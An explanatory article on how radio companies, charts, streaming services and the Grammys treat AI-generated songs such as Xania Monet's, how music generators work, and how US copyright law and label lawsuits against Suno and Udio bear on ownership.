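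The memo came less than three weeks after Telisha Jones appeared on CBS as the woman behind Monet. Poleman didn't mention her, and justified the policy with iHeart's own listener surveys.

### Which AI songs iHeart rules out

Trade reporters described a broader promise than the one in the memo. Venta (2025), in *iHeart Launches Anti-AI “Guaranteed Human” Campaign*, cited unnamed sources who said iHeart's stations would carry no AI-generated content, including music. According to Radio Ink's *iHeartMedia Draws Industry Line Against AI Voices With New Policy*, the policy "explicitly prohibits" synthetic music. Poleman's sentence about music covers only songs with a synthetic singer presented as human, so a station could still play a woman singing over a backing track from Suno, which the broader promise would rule out.

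Monet is a harder case. If "pretending" means hiding the truth, Monet had stopped by the time of the memo. If it means imitating a human voice, any realistic AI singer is pretending, even if its maker is open about it.

Romel Murphy said at the Mayan that iHeart pulled Monet "because she's AI", in Lawrence's paraphrase. That fits the second reading or the broader promise. Murphy is the only source for both the removal and the reason, and Lawrence gives no date for the removal. But iHeart stations had been playing Monet that autumn, so Murphy's story is plausible.

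The narrower promise is also easier to keep. If professional songwriters use Suno as often as they have privately told Billboard's Kristin Robinson, a station that plays current hits can't guarantee that those songs were made without AI.

Other radio companies have set different limits. Saga Communications, which also played Monet, has human presenters but uses AI copies of human voices for promotional announcements on its 113 stations, Radio Ink reported.

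### Bandcamp and the distributors

Bandcamp, an online shop where musicians sell directly to fans, has a stricter rule than Poleman's memo. It bans music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI", according to the statement in The Needle Drop's *Bandcamp bans AI music from the platform*, even if the maker discloses the AI. Bandcamp published the rule on 13 January 2026 and may remove music on suspicion alone, according to Side-Line's *Bandcamp bans AI music uploads with new generative AI policy*. Bandcamp therefore doesn't have to prove how someone made a track, but a human musician could lose a page by mistake.

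Some AI songs never reach a shop or a streaming service. Independent artists usually need a distributor to deliver their music to Spotify and its rivals. In April 2026 the distributor Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore revealed that they were automatically blocking tracks made even partly with unlicensed music generators, which they called "pirate studios". Music Business Worldwide mentioned the policy in *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*, a report on a wider campaign by record companies. The policy could matter more than any chart rule to an artist who relies on one of these distributors.

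### National charts that exclude AI songs

In January 2026 IFPI Sweden, the record industry body that compiles the country's official chart, excluded an AI song from it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden’s Official Charts*. The song, "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you are not mine") by an act called Jacub, had reached No. 1 on Spotify's Swedish Top 50. The journalist Emanuel Karlsten had traced it to executives connected to a Danish publishing and marketing firm.

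The producers, who called themselves Team Jacub, replied that they hadn't simply "pressed a button" and that people had guided the process, with AI as a supporting tool. They would not say clearly whether Jacub was a real person. TechRepublic's *Bandcamp and Sweden Hit Back Against AI-Generated Music* reported that IFPI Sweden excluded the song because it was mainly AI-generated. That test did not depend on the producers' effort or the song's popularity.

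IFPI's international organisation adopted a broader set of rules on 30 July 2026. Under the principles that IFPI (2026) published, a chart must exclude a recording made with generative AI if there is reason to believe that it fails any of these tests:

1. The AI service is "properly authorised and lawful".
2. The recording is substantially human made.
3. It raises no concerns about manipulated streams or chart positions.
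4. It complies with the law, including copyright and people's rights over their own voice and image.
5. Its release doesn't breach the AI service's terms.
6. Listeners can see a suitable notice that the maker used AI.

IFPI immediately applied the principles to the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, North Africa, South Africa and Southeast Asia. It named 24 more national charts where it was working to introduce them, including those of Germany, France, South Korea and Sweden. The main US and British charts were on neither list.

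Record companies had proposed the same tests a day earlier. All three major labels backed them and have a commercial interest in the first, because it gives AI companies a reason to buy licences from the labels. Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026) pointed out that this test would restrict artists to fully licensed AI tools, which are a small minority. A singer who used an unlicensed generator for a few seconds of strings could fail it even if people had made everything else on the record, so it does little to measure human artistry. It would also be hard to enforce, because artists would have to declare every tool they had used.

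Suno's status under this test is unclear. Warner settled with the company in November 2025 and became its partner, while Universal and Sony are still suing it.

The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) adopted a simpler version. From the chart dated 31 August 2026, a recording that involves generative AI must be substantially human made and raise no concerns about manipulation to qualify, according to ARIA (2026). ARIA's conditions don't include the licence test, although its chief executive, Annabelle Herd, criticised "unlicensed AI output" when announcing them. ARIA can remove a song from past charts and ask for a No. 1 award back, and an excluded song can't win an ARIA Award. Artists can appeal.

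ARIA acted after a dispute over a cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" by Josh Fawaz, a DJ and producer from Queensland. The cover reached No. 2 on ARIA's chart of Australian singles in May and stayed on the chart for 16 weeks. Fawaz later changed the credits to disclose that the vocals and drums were AI-generated. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework*, ARIA then told CBC News that the track failed the new test "based on information provided by the artist". If exclusion depends on what artists disclose, they have an incentive to hide their use of AI. ARIA can take back awards, but that weakens the incentive only if someone discovers the AI use later.

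### The recording and the song

ARIA separates AI-generated from AI-assisted recordings using definitions that the music industry announced in July 2026 for a voluntary labelling scheme. A recording is AI-Generated if AI produced all or "the primary portion of the creative elements", according to MusicRow's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026). Music Business Worldwide reported that an AI lead vocal alone puts a recording in that class. A recording is AI-Assisted if people made most of it and AI supplied some expressive elements.

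SIQA shares one category name with the industry's labeling system but defines it differently. Monet's songs fit SIQA's AI-Assisted class, but they are AI-Generated under the industry's system because Suno generates the vocals. A maker could therefore truthfully label the same track AI-Assisted on SIQA's registry and AI-Generated on a streaming service.

The industry's definitions concern recordings, which are only part of what songwriters mean by a song. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) criticised the new rules for ignoring AI-assisted writing. A singer who performs lyrics from ChatGPT could still qualify, whereas Fawaz's cover of "Like a Prayer" was excluded even though people wrote the song.

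A practical reason to judge the recording is that detection software can analyse the sound, but nobody can hear whether a person or a chatbot wrote the lyrics. The rule is still hard on a lyricist like Jones.

### What streaming services label

Most of the large streaming services accept AI songs and label them, but they don't all label the same thing. The French service Deezer has detected and tagged fully AI-generated tracks since June 2025. In June 2026 it received nearly 90,000 of them a day, more than half of all new uploads on the busiest days. Deezer withholds royalties for streams it considers fraudulent. TIDAL went further in June 2026 with a policy of paying no royalties on tracks it identifies as fully AI-generated, even when the listeners are real.

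In March 2026, Apple Music introduced a tagging system that relies on labels and distributors to declare AI content. In August it said it would label songs that were, in Music Business Worldwide's paraphrase, "materially generated" with AI.

Spotify's main label is about the artist's identity. In mid-September 2026 it was due to start adding an "AI Persona" badge to profiles whose name and pictures appear to represent a realistic person who doesn't exist. Makers can declare this themselves, and Spotify also reviews profiles with large enough audiences. Listeners can tap the badge to see whether the maker or Spotify identified the act as an AI Persona. By default, Spotify leaves AI Personas out of its editorial and algorithmic recommendations, but listeners who follow such acts can still have them recommended.

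Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*, noted that the badge is mainly about whether the artist is human, not about the songs. That addresses Gayle King's worry about Monet's fan letters, but it also produces some odd results. Someone who releases Suno songs under a cartoon face probably wouldn't get the badge, and neither would Fenix Flexin, who is a real person whether or not AI made the voice on "Rubberz". A shy singer who recorded every note herself but used a realistic AI portrait could get one. Spotify's separate AI Credits system shows how an artist used AI in the music, but only if the artist discloses it.

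### Billboard counts them and plans to label them

Billboard has no rule against AI songs. On 25 August 2026, the day ARIA announced its ban, Billboard promised to identify which songs on its charts and in its articles use AI. For now, AI-generated music can still chart in the US but will carry a label, according to Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026).

This position is reasonable for a company that says it measures what people play and buy, because leaving out a song that half a million people stream would make the chart less accurate. Herd also described ARIA's charts as a "transparent measurement" of what Australians consume, which is hard to reconcile with removing a song they had listened to for 16 weeks. But charts also serve as advertising and as a mark of success, and ARIA doesn't want to give either to unlicensed AI music.

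Luminate, Billboard's data supplier, announced its own labelling system on the same day. Its software first flags songs and artists that seem likely to be AI, and audio matching then confirms the result. Luminate concentrates on heavily streamed music from 2023 onwards, so a song without a label may not have been checked. The labels were due to reach users of Luminate's data service later in 2026.

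Luminate (2026) showed what a label would look like with a picture of Xania Monet and "How Was I Supposed to Know?", marked "AI Generated". Luminate defines an AI Generated song as "a fully AI-created track", but Jones wrote the lyrics to this one. Either the definition covers only the sound of the recording, or Luminate chose a bad example. A reader who saw the label on a Billboard chart could not tell that a poet had written the words.

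### What the Grammys will accept

The Recording Academy's approach is to consider each human contribution separately. Under the Recording Academy's *GRAMMY Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026), which govern the ceremony on 7 February 2027, only human creators can enter, receive a nomination or win. A work with no human authorship can't compete in any category. One that includes AI material can compete, on these conditions:

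- The human contribution must be "meaningful and more than de minimis". The academy defines *de minimis* as "so minor as to merit disregard".
- That contribution must be relevant to the category. A songwriting entry needs meaningful human work on the music, the lyrics or both, and a performance entry needs it in the performance.
- Nobody can win for the AI-generated part.

Harvey Mason Jr., the academy's chief executive, explained the rule more plainly, according to The Daily Dot's *New competition, Future Sound Awards, promises to become “the Grammys”* (2025). A song that people write and AI performs can enter a writing category, and one that AI writes and a person sings can enter a performance category. MyJoyOnline reported that when the academy introduced the rule in 2023, Mason said there would be no award for "someone who just prompted AI".

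Under the rule, nobody has to decide whether a whole track is human or artificial. Jones could enter as a lyricist without claiming to have sung. Eric Bellinger could enter for his own singing on "Influence", but nobody could win for the AI voice of Aries Ivory.

The rule's weakness is the word "meaningful". The rulebook sets no minimum share, so it is unclear whether one line in a chorus would count, even if it were the best thing in the song. The academy decides each case "in its sole discretion" and can demand more information from entrants, disqualify them and take back a Grammy later. It needs those powers because, like SIQA, it relies heavily on what people tell it about their own work.

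### Alston's middle way

Shamielle Alston wants awards to honour what she calls human creative direction. In her October 2026 essay for Hypebot, she asked where a work's concept came from and who shaped its "emotional intention". She objected to rejecting music simply because it involved AI. She also proposed that any awards organisation that honours AI music "should be able to explain what it believes it is recognizing", though she did not expect them all to give the same explanation.

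Alston argues that awards can honour AI music if their organisers explain themselves. She has a stake in this argument because her own academy is about to honour such work through its Ellison Awards, which are open to AI music.

Her second proposal is still good, and easy to adopt. The Grammys meet it fairly well, because entrants can tell from a category's name which human work counts. SIQA's song of the year award doesn't meet it, because its name doesn't show whether voters were rewarding Jones's lyrics, the sound of Monet's voice or the choice of the best version from Suno.

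Creative direction is harder to judge. Alston would give credit for directing the software, while the Recording Academy wants human authorship in the category being judged. Under Alston's approach, someone who spent a week steering Suno towards the right vocal might deserve an award for direction but not one for singing. Judges would also need drafts, prompts and discarded versions to check how much direction someone gave, and Alston's essay doesn't include a procedure for collecting them.

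### One song under every rule

The table applies each rule to "How Was I Supposed to Know?", assuming the song is popular enough to chart in each country. Jones wrote the lyrics and Suno generated the rest.

| Institution | What decides the case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| iHeartMedia | The singer is synthetic | Refused, according to Murphy |
| Bandcamp | Suno made the recording | Refused |
| Sweden's official chart | The track is mainly AI-generated | Refused |
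| IFPI's own charts | The lead vocal is AI, and Suno's licences are incomplete | Refused |
| ARIA | The lead vocal is AI | Refused |
| TIDAL | Whether human lyrics stop it counting as fully AI-generated | Probably labelled, with no royalties |
| Deezer | The sound of the recording | Probably labelled |
| Apple Music | AI generated a material part of the song | Labelled |
| Spotify | Monet looks like a real person | Admitted with a badge on the profile, but not recommended by default |
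| Billboard | AI use doesn't affect eligibility | Admitted, to be labelled |
| Grammys, performance | No person sang | Refused |
| Grammys, songwriting | Jones wrote the lyrics | Admissible |
| Ellison Awards | How far Jones directed the work | Probably admissible |

The song's release date complicates the Grammy songwriting result. Luminate dates the song to 6 August 2025, before the eligibility period for the 2027 awards began on 31 August. But the academy accepts R&B tracks from a previous year's album if nobody entered them the year before and the album hasn't already won a major Grammy. If the song counts as a track from *Unfolded*, its age alone wouldn't exclude it. The academy also requires recordings to be "non-infringing" and would have to consider any allegation that this one isn't.

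Jones could change several of these results by hiring a singer to record the same words and tune. The memo's wording would no longer keep the song off iHeart, and the singer could compete for a performance Grammy. If Jones released it under her own name and face, Spotify would have no reason to add the badge. The song's chart classification would be less certain, because an AI-made "key instrumental" can also put a track in the AI-Generated class. Bandcamp would probably still refuse it.

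A singer who performed lyrics from ChatGPT with a live band would face fewer restrictions than Jones. She could probably get on iHeart, Bandcamp and the Australian chart without an AI label, but Jones would still have the better claim to a songwriting Grammy.

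## How much of an AI song its maker creates

Most of these rules depend on how much of a song its maker created, the first question that divides supporters and critics of AI music. Jones wrote the words of "How Was I Supposed to Know?" and Suno generated the music from her prompts. Supporters would credit her with some of the music because she described it and rejected the versions she disliked, while critics would say she only requested it. Knowing what a music generator does with a prompt helps in judging between these views.

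### From lyrics to sound

A digital recording is a list of numbers, with tens of thousands for every second of sound. Most generators work with a much shorter description of the sound, as Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*. An encoder compresses recordings into these descriptions, and a decoder turns the descriptions back into audio. A generative model trained on many such descriptions produces new ones, which the decoder turns into audio.

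MusicGen, an open research model from 2023, is a simple example. Its encoder divides each second of music into 50 frames and describes each frame with four tokens, each an entry from a fixed list of 2,048. The first token describes the frame roughly, and the other three correct that description. MusicGen must therefore produce 200 tokens for each second of music, or 6,000 for a 30-second clip. At that rate, a three-minute song would take 36,000.

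The model generates a song from beginning to end. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, based on the prompt and the music so far, then picks among them at random, weighted by those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a different tune each time.

Other systems produce the whole song at once. *DiffRhythm* (2025), which generates full-length songs with vocals, first converts the lyrics and the requested style into numbers. It then refines random noise, step by step, into a "latent", a compressed description of the song made of continuous values instead of entries from a list. A decoder turns the latent into sound.

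Some newer systems combine the two methods, with one model outlining the song and another filling in the sound. In Qwen-Music, released in 2026, the first model uses only 25 tokens per second, which encode the words and pitches, and the second model adds most of the acoustic detail. The first model therefore produces something close to what a songwriter would give a band.

Suno hasn't published a technical report, so outsiders can't tell which of these designs it uses. Modrzejewski and colleagues found that most developers don't disclose their training data. The research systems show how lyrics and a prompt can become a song, but Suno may work quite differently.

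The prompt reaches the model as numbers too. Some systems convert it with software trained to give a recording and its written description similar numbers. MuLan, the software used in Google's MusicLM, was trained on 44 million recordings. Such software gives "soulful vocals" numbers close to those of recordings that people have described in similar terms. The user picks the phrase, but its musical meaning comes from other people's recordings and descriptions.

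Many developers also train their models further on which outputs people prefer. A user of such a system chooses among songs that already lean towards popular taste, so a pleasing result is weaker evidence of the user's own taste.

### What the user decides

The lyrics usually contain far more instructions than the prompt. In an example from *YuE* (2025), an open song-making model, the only description of the music is the word "Rap", and the lyrics that follow are divided into verse and chorus. A test prompt for *ACE-Step* (2025), another open model, lists "jazz, smooth jazz, bebop, cool jazz, fusion, latin jazz" before its lyrics. Those styles differ a good deal, and the user leaves the mixture to the model.

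Users can get more control by doing more of the work. Suno's editing tools let them replace one section of a song, upload a melody they have sung, and export the vocals and instruments as separate tracks. The table compares a song made from lyrics and a short prompt with one that a more active user could make.

| Part of the song | With lyrics and a short prompt | With more work |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The user fixes them | Rewrite a line and generate it again |
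| Order of verses and choruses | The user largely fixes it | Cut or move sections |
| Genre, tempo and type of voice | The user steers them | Upload a recording as a guide |
| Melody | The software supplies it | Sing or play a tune and upload it |
| Phrasing and vocal tone | The software supplies them | Replace a section, or record a singer |
| Instrumental parts | The software supplies them | Export the tracks and replay some of them |
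| Balance between voice and instruments | The software supplies it | Export the tracks and mix them |

An uploaded vocal makes a particularly big difference. *Versatile Framework for Song Generation with Prompt-based Control* (2025) tested VersBand, a system that can build a song around a real recorded vocal. It produced better results this way than when it generated the vocal itself, because the recording gave it a more accurate melody, rhythm and style to follow. Starting from a real backing track worked less well than starting from a written score, partly because the notes in an accompaniment don't match those a singer would sing.

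Jones showed none of these techniques on CBS. She may do more in private, but on that evidence most of her musical work is choosing.

By a rough calculation, picking the best of 64 versions determines little of a song. The choice provides as much information as six yes-or-no answers, which are enough to distinguish 64 possibilities. MusicGen's tokens can hold 2,200 such answers for each second of music, or almost 400,000 for three minutes. If the user divided the song into eight sections and picked each from 64 versions, the choices would provide 48 answers.

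These numbers don't measure creativity. Most of the 400,000 answers concern details no listener would notice, and one good choice can make a weak song good. Photographers don't decide the colour of every leaf either. But the calculation explains why a person can spend all evening rejecting songs and still have determined very little about the one they keep.

### What the Copyright Office protects

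US copyright law addresses the same problem by treating a song and a recording of it as two separate works. The song, or musical work, consists of the melody, rhythm or harmony and any lyrics, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Group Registration of Musical Works on an Album (GRAM)*. A recording's authors are usually its performers, its producers or both. A producer can qualify by capturing, manipulating or editing the sounds, according to the office's *Author(s) of the Sound Recordings*.

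The U.S. Copyright Office published a report on AI and copyright on 29 January 2025. It had received more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on whether AI output could be copyrighted, according to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*. The Office said that human authors do not lose copyright protection by using AI as an aid. A singer who uses AI to remove hiss from a recording still has a copyright in the performance.

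Copyright can protect AI-generated material only if a person determined enough of what the work expresses. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) gives two ways this can happen. Something a person made may be visible or audible in the output, or a person may creatively arrange or modify the output.

The Copyright Office's report concluded that prompts alone "do not provide sufficient human control" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025). To demonstrate this, the Office gave an image generator a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper. The software added details that weren't in the prompt, including a human hand holding the paper. Jones's prompts similarly left details for Suno to fill in.

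The Office also rejected the argument that repeated prompting makes someone an author. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* notes that the Office compared that argument to the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which hard work alone could earn a copyright. The Supreme Court rejected that theory in *Feist*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory. J. Frequency's "hard work" behind the scenes would therefore count toward authorship only if it added something of his own to the music.

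The Office based its finding about prompts on the technology that was generally available at the time. If a future generator followed written instructions as precisely as a pianist follows a score, the person who wrote them could count as an author under the same reasoning.

Copyright can also protect the way someone selects and arranges AI-generated material, but this protection doesn't cover the material itself. In 2023 the Office accepted a claim to the text of a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and to the way its maker had combined words and pictures. It refused to protect the individual pictures, which came from the image generator Midjourney. Similarly, Jones might have a copyright in her choice and ordering of the 24 songs on the album *Unfolded*, which would stop someone from copying the collection as she arranged it. That copyright would not give her rights over any individual guitar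 part.

Ownership is less clear when a person starts with their own work and the AI transforms it. An applicant named Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had software redraw it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused several times to register the result, and Sahni's side sued in May 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). A musician who uploads a hummed tune and gets back a full orchestral arrangement is in a similar position. The tune should still belong to the musician if listeners can hear it in the result, but the orchestral parts might not.

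### The two court cases

Courts have settled only the easiest question, which is whether a machine can be an author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named the Creativity Machine, a system he had built, as the author and said it had made the picture on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal and gave no reasons, as Bomboy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

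The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", but the appeals court held that an author must be human. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* describes the ruling as covering works made entirely by autonomous AI. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

The case does little to settle Jones's position, because she has never claimed that Suno is an author. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* points out that the ruling left open how much a person must contribute to work made with AI. A second case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, concerns that question.

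Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place in a Colorado State Fair art competition. He told the Copyright Office that he had entered revisions and prompts at least 624 times, but he wouldn't disclose the prompts, according to Reed Smith's *How to Navigate the Distinction Between AI-Generated Material and AI-Assistive Use*. The Office asked him to exclude the AI-generated material from his claim. He refused, and the Office rejected his application in December 2022 and later denied two requests to reconsider. He sued in September 2024.

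Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde, although the defendant argued that the camera had merely recorded what was in front of it. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reported that Allen also argued in his August 2025 motion that nobody could call his picture ordinary, because it "literally won a state art competition".

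The prize is weak evidence that Allen made the picture, because it shows only that the judges liked it. The comparison with a camera is a much stronger argument. A tourist can get a copyright in a holiday photo after a second's thought, so it seems odd to refuse one to Allen, who worked through 624 prompts. The usual answer is that even the tourist decides where to stand and what to put in the frame. The photographer in the 1884 case also posed Wilde and arranged the costume, background and light, while Allen could only describe a scene and see what Midjourney produced.

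The U.S. Copyright Office made a version of this argument in January 2026. Its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) portrays Allen as having picked a favourite image and then revised it modestly. The Office would probably have registered those revisions if he had limited his claim to them. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* also makes this point.

The law firm McBrayer expected the Colorado court to rule in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending in late May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* listed no decision at the end of August. If Allen wins, people who make songs by prompting will have a much better claim to the music. Until a court decides otherwise, the Office's position is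 the best guide to what they own.

### Who owns a Monet song

The table shows how the Office's approach would apply to a song made the way Jones demonstrated on CBS, if she wrote every word and nobody edited the recording much afterwards.

| Element | Who or what made it | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Jones | Copyright belongs to her |
| Melody and chords | Suno | No copyright |
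| Vocal performance | Suno | No copyright |
| Arrangement | Suno | No copyright |
| Recording | Suno, with Jones choosing the version | Probably no copyright, except in any creative human edits |

Copyright protected Jones's poems as soon as she wrote them down, regardless of what she did in Suno. US law protects a work from the moment someone fixes it in a copy, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Circular 50* explains.

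Her lyrics also give her some control over a recording that she may not own. Anyone who uploaded all of "How Was I Supposed to Know?" to a streaming service would be copying her lyrics along with Suno's music, and she could object to that even if nobody owns the singing and the guitar.

If the table is right, a stranger could still use software to remove the vocals and then release the backing track, sample the drums for a rap song, or write new words to the tune. They wouldn't need Jones's permission, provided none of her lyrics remained and the music didn't copy somebody else's song. They would be taking a risk, though, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a musician wrote or replayed part of the track.

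US law lets people record their own versions of a song once its owner has released it, but they owe the owner of the musical work a fee, so anyone who recorded a cover with her words would have to pay. It is less clear whether a stranger could pay that fee and duplicate Monet's recording, because the statute requires permission from the owner of the recording's copyright, and there may be no such owner.

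It is also unclear whether Jones has registered any of Monet's songs with the Copyright Office. Wieduwilt (2025), in *AI artist Xania Monet creator reveals identity on CBS Mornings*, discussed the Office's guidance but didn't mention a registration, and neither did the main reports on Monet's career. Jones can hold a copyright without registering it, but under US law she would generally have to register before suing someone for copying her work.

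An accurate application would probably claim the lyrics and exclude the music and the recording, since applicants must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. Allen lost his registration over this requirement. Jones would have less reason to resist it, because she could still claim the lyrics, which she says are "a hundred percent me".

Wieduwilt also mentioned the changing rules of performing rights organisations, which collect royalties for songwriters when stations and venues play their songs. Joining one of their databases is separate from registering copyright. It can help a writer get paid, but it doesn't make anyone the legal author of a melody.

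### What a record label gets

A label that signs a singer normally wants the recordings most, because owning them lets it stop other companies from selling copies. But perhaps nobody can own an AI artist's recordings. Suno can promise a customer every right it has in a song, and the customer can pass those rights on to a label, but these contracts can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise. Reed Smith's *DOJ Files SCOTUS Brief Opposing Thaler's Bid* makes a similar point, that a contract can't turn a machine into an author.

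Reports suggest that Hallwood holds an exclusive licence to Monet's recordings and that Jones kept the rights to her lyrics. If so, the label has paid for the least protected part of the songs. Hallwood might have to ask Jones to object, using her rights in the lyrics, if someone copied a whole track, and neither of them might be able to act if only the instrumental were copied. A careful label would have asked for some rights in the lyrics, and Hallwood may have done so, but the contract isn't public.

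The deal can still make business sense. Hallwood can have the official files, access to Monet's profiles and a promise that Jones will deliver new songs only to Hallwood. Trademark law can stop other people from releasing music as Xania Monet. Most listeners will play the version on the official profile, even if the law lets others copy the guitar.

The label could get firmer rights by involving more people in making the songs. A hired arranger could write new string parts, or a singer could record the vocal again. Hiring them would bring back some of the studio costs that Jones avoided by using Suno, which may be one reason labels don't always do it. Reed Smith advises companies to concentrate on the contributions they can protect and to keep evidence of them. For songs made with Suno, that would mean saving drafts, hummed melodies and editing sessions.

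### Authors in law and in art

Supporters of AI music can fairly object that copyright law was designed to decide who can stop other people from copying something, not who deserves an award. Copyright can cover a dull email, but it doesn't let a painter own a new style, however brilliant it is.

The legal idea of an author sometimes differs from the artistic one. If a company commissions a recording as a "work made for hire", the law treats the company as the author, even though other people made it. Hollywood studios use the same rule for films, but most people still think of *Psycho* as Alfred Hitchcock's film.

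AI artists can usefully be compared to film directors. A director may not act, write the script or operate the camera, and much of the job is asking for another take and choosing the best one. In her Hypebot column, Shamielle Alston describes people who use AI to make music they could already hear in their minds. Someone who has a particular sound in mind and keeps working until the software produces it is doing a kind of directing, even if the Copyright Office would grant them no rights for it.

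But directors can usually change one detail of a performance and keep the rest, while someone who regenerates a song gets a whole new performance. Suno's editing tools reduce this difference, and a user who replaces a weak chorus, uploads a tune and rebuilds the backing track can reasonably claim to be directing. Judging by the CBS interview, Jones is more like a producer choosing between finished demos.

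Jones's role in the songs may be closest to Bernie Taupin's. Taupin wrote lyrics and gave them to Elton John, who set them to music and sang them. Nobody credits Taupin with composing the tune of "Your Song", or thinks he is less of an artist because he didn't. Jones also starts with finished words and gets back a melody and a voice, so she has a strong claim to half of the songwriting.

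## The dispute over the songs used to train music generators

Software trained on other people's recordings produced the tune and the voice on Monet's records. Musicians such as SZA and Kenneth Blume call this training stealing, while Suno calls it fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without a licence. By December 2026 no US court had decided whether training a music generator this way is fair use.

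### Why a generator needs so many songs

To train a music generator, the developer's software hides part of a recording or covers it with noise, and the model predicts the missing sound. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its next prediction slightly better.

If a developer used only ten soul ballads, the model could predict them well by memorising them, and users would get the same ten ballads back. A model trained on millions of recordings can't store everything, so it does better by learning what the songs share, such as how singers stretch the last word of a line. The training data also needs variety, because users will request anything from bebop to a gospel choir over a drum machine. Even a model trained on millions of recordings can memorise a hit, since the song may appear in the data dozens of times as reissues, live versions and covers.

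Suno told a court that it had used "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). Suno put the number of files in the tens of millions. Ten million three-minute recordings would take 57 years to play.

Suno has admitted downloading at least some of the audio from YouTube with a free tool called YT-DLP, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), a summary from a site that follows copyright cases. Suno denies that this was unlawful.

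### The soundalikes

In June 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner sued two rival music generators, Suno in Boston and Udio in New York. They alleged that both companies had copied recordings on a huge scale to train their models. Neither company had published a list of its training data, so the labels had to infer from the generated songs which recordings the companies had used.

The record companies' lawyers entered descriptions of famous records into Suno and Udio, sometimes with the lyrics, and kept the closest results. Suno produced songs resembling Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", and Udio produced one resembling Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You". The complaints printed the generated melodies next to the originals.

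US copyright in a recording covers only the actual sounds on it, and anyone may imitate those sounds by making new ones, so the labels couldn't sue over the resemblance itself. They offered the soundalikes as evidence that the models had learned from the originals. The evidence was decent but not conclusive, because a prompt containing Berry's lyrics steers the software strongly toward his song, and a model could have learned the tune from one of the many cover versions.

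The soundalikes matter less now. In its 2024 answer, Suno conceded that the recordings it had used presumably included the labels' own. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) recounts that the labels later got access to Suno's training data through the court and could look for their recordings directly. Their first complaint had named 560 recordings as examples. In 2026 they asked to add 61,026 more works, but Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused and suggested a separate suit. Universal and Sony filed one on 18 September over 60,202 recordings.

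That number greatly increases the possible damages. For each work, a US court can award as little as $750 in an ordinary case and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. If every recording counted separately, damages in the first suit would be at most $84 million. In the second, they would range from $45 million to about $9 billion.

### Who has settled and who is still suing

The three major labels have gone different ways:

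| Label | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Warner | Settled in November 2025, now a partner | Settled in November 2025 |
| Universal | Two suits continuing | Settled in October 2025 |
| Sony | Two suits continuing | Unsettled, with a second suit filed in July 2026 |

Sony's newer case against Udio covers 30,000 tracks, according to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. Sony filed it after a judge refused to expand the original suit, as also happened with Suno.

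The companies did not disclose any sums when they settled, but some terms are public. Suno agreed with Warner to retire its existing models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*. It also signed deals with BMG and the distributor Believe, and capped the number of songs its subscribers can download each month. Udio had to give up more in its settlement with Universal, and stopped letting users download their songs at all. That restriction would have made Udio useless to Jones, who needed recordings she could release.

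On 9 September 2026 Suno launched v6, its first licensed models, and said it was retiring the old ones the same day. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the company had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" without any data from Universal or Sony, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026). Brody said the training data included licensed music and "user data". Suno explained that the user data consists of people's preferences between the two versions it makes of each song.

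Universal and Sony allege that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. The preference data may be one such route, though this is a guess. Users had spent years choosing between songs from the old models, so what v6 learned about popular taste may come partly from models trained on unlicensed recordings. It's unclear whether that would break any law, since a record of which song a customer preferred isn't a copy of any recording.

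The labels also claim that Suno illegally broke through YouTube's rolling cipher, a changing code that scrambles the addresses of its audio files. US law forbids breaking through a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and this claim may survive even if Suno wins on fair use. Suno replies that the labels have no standing to bring the claim and disputes that the cipher is the kind of lock the law covers. It also accuses the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music.

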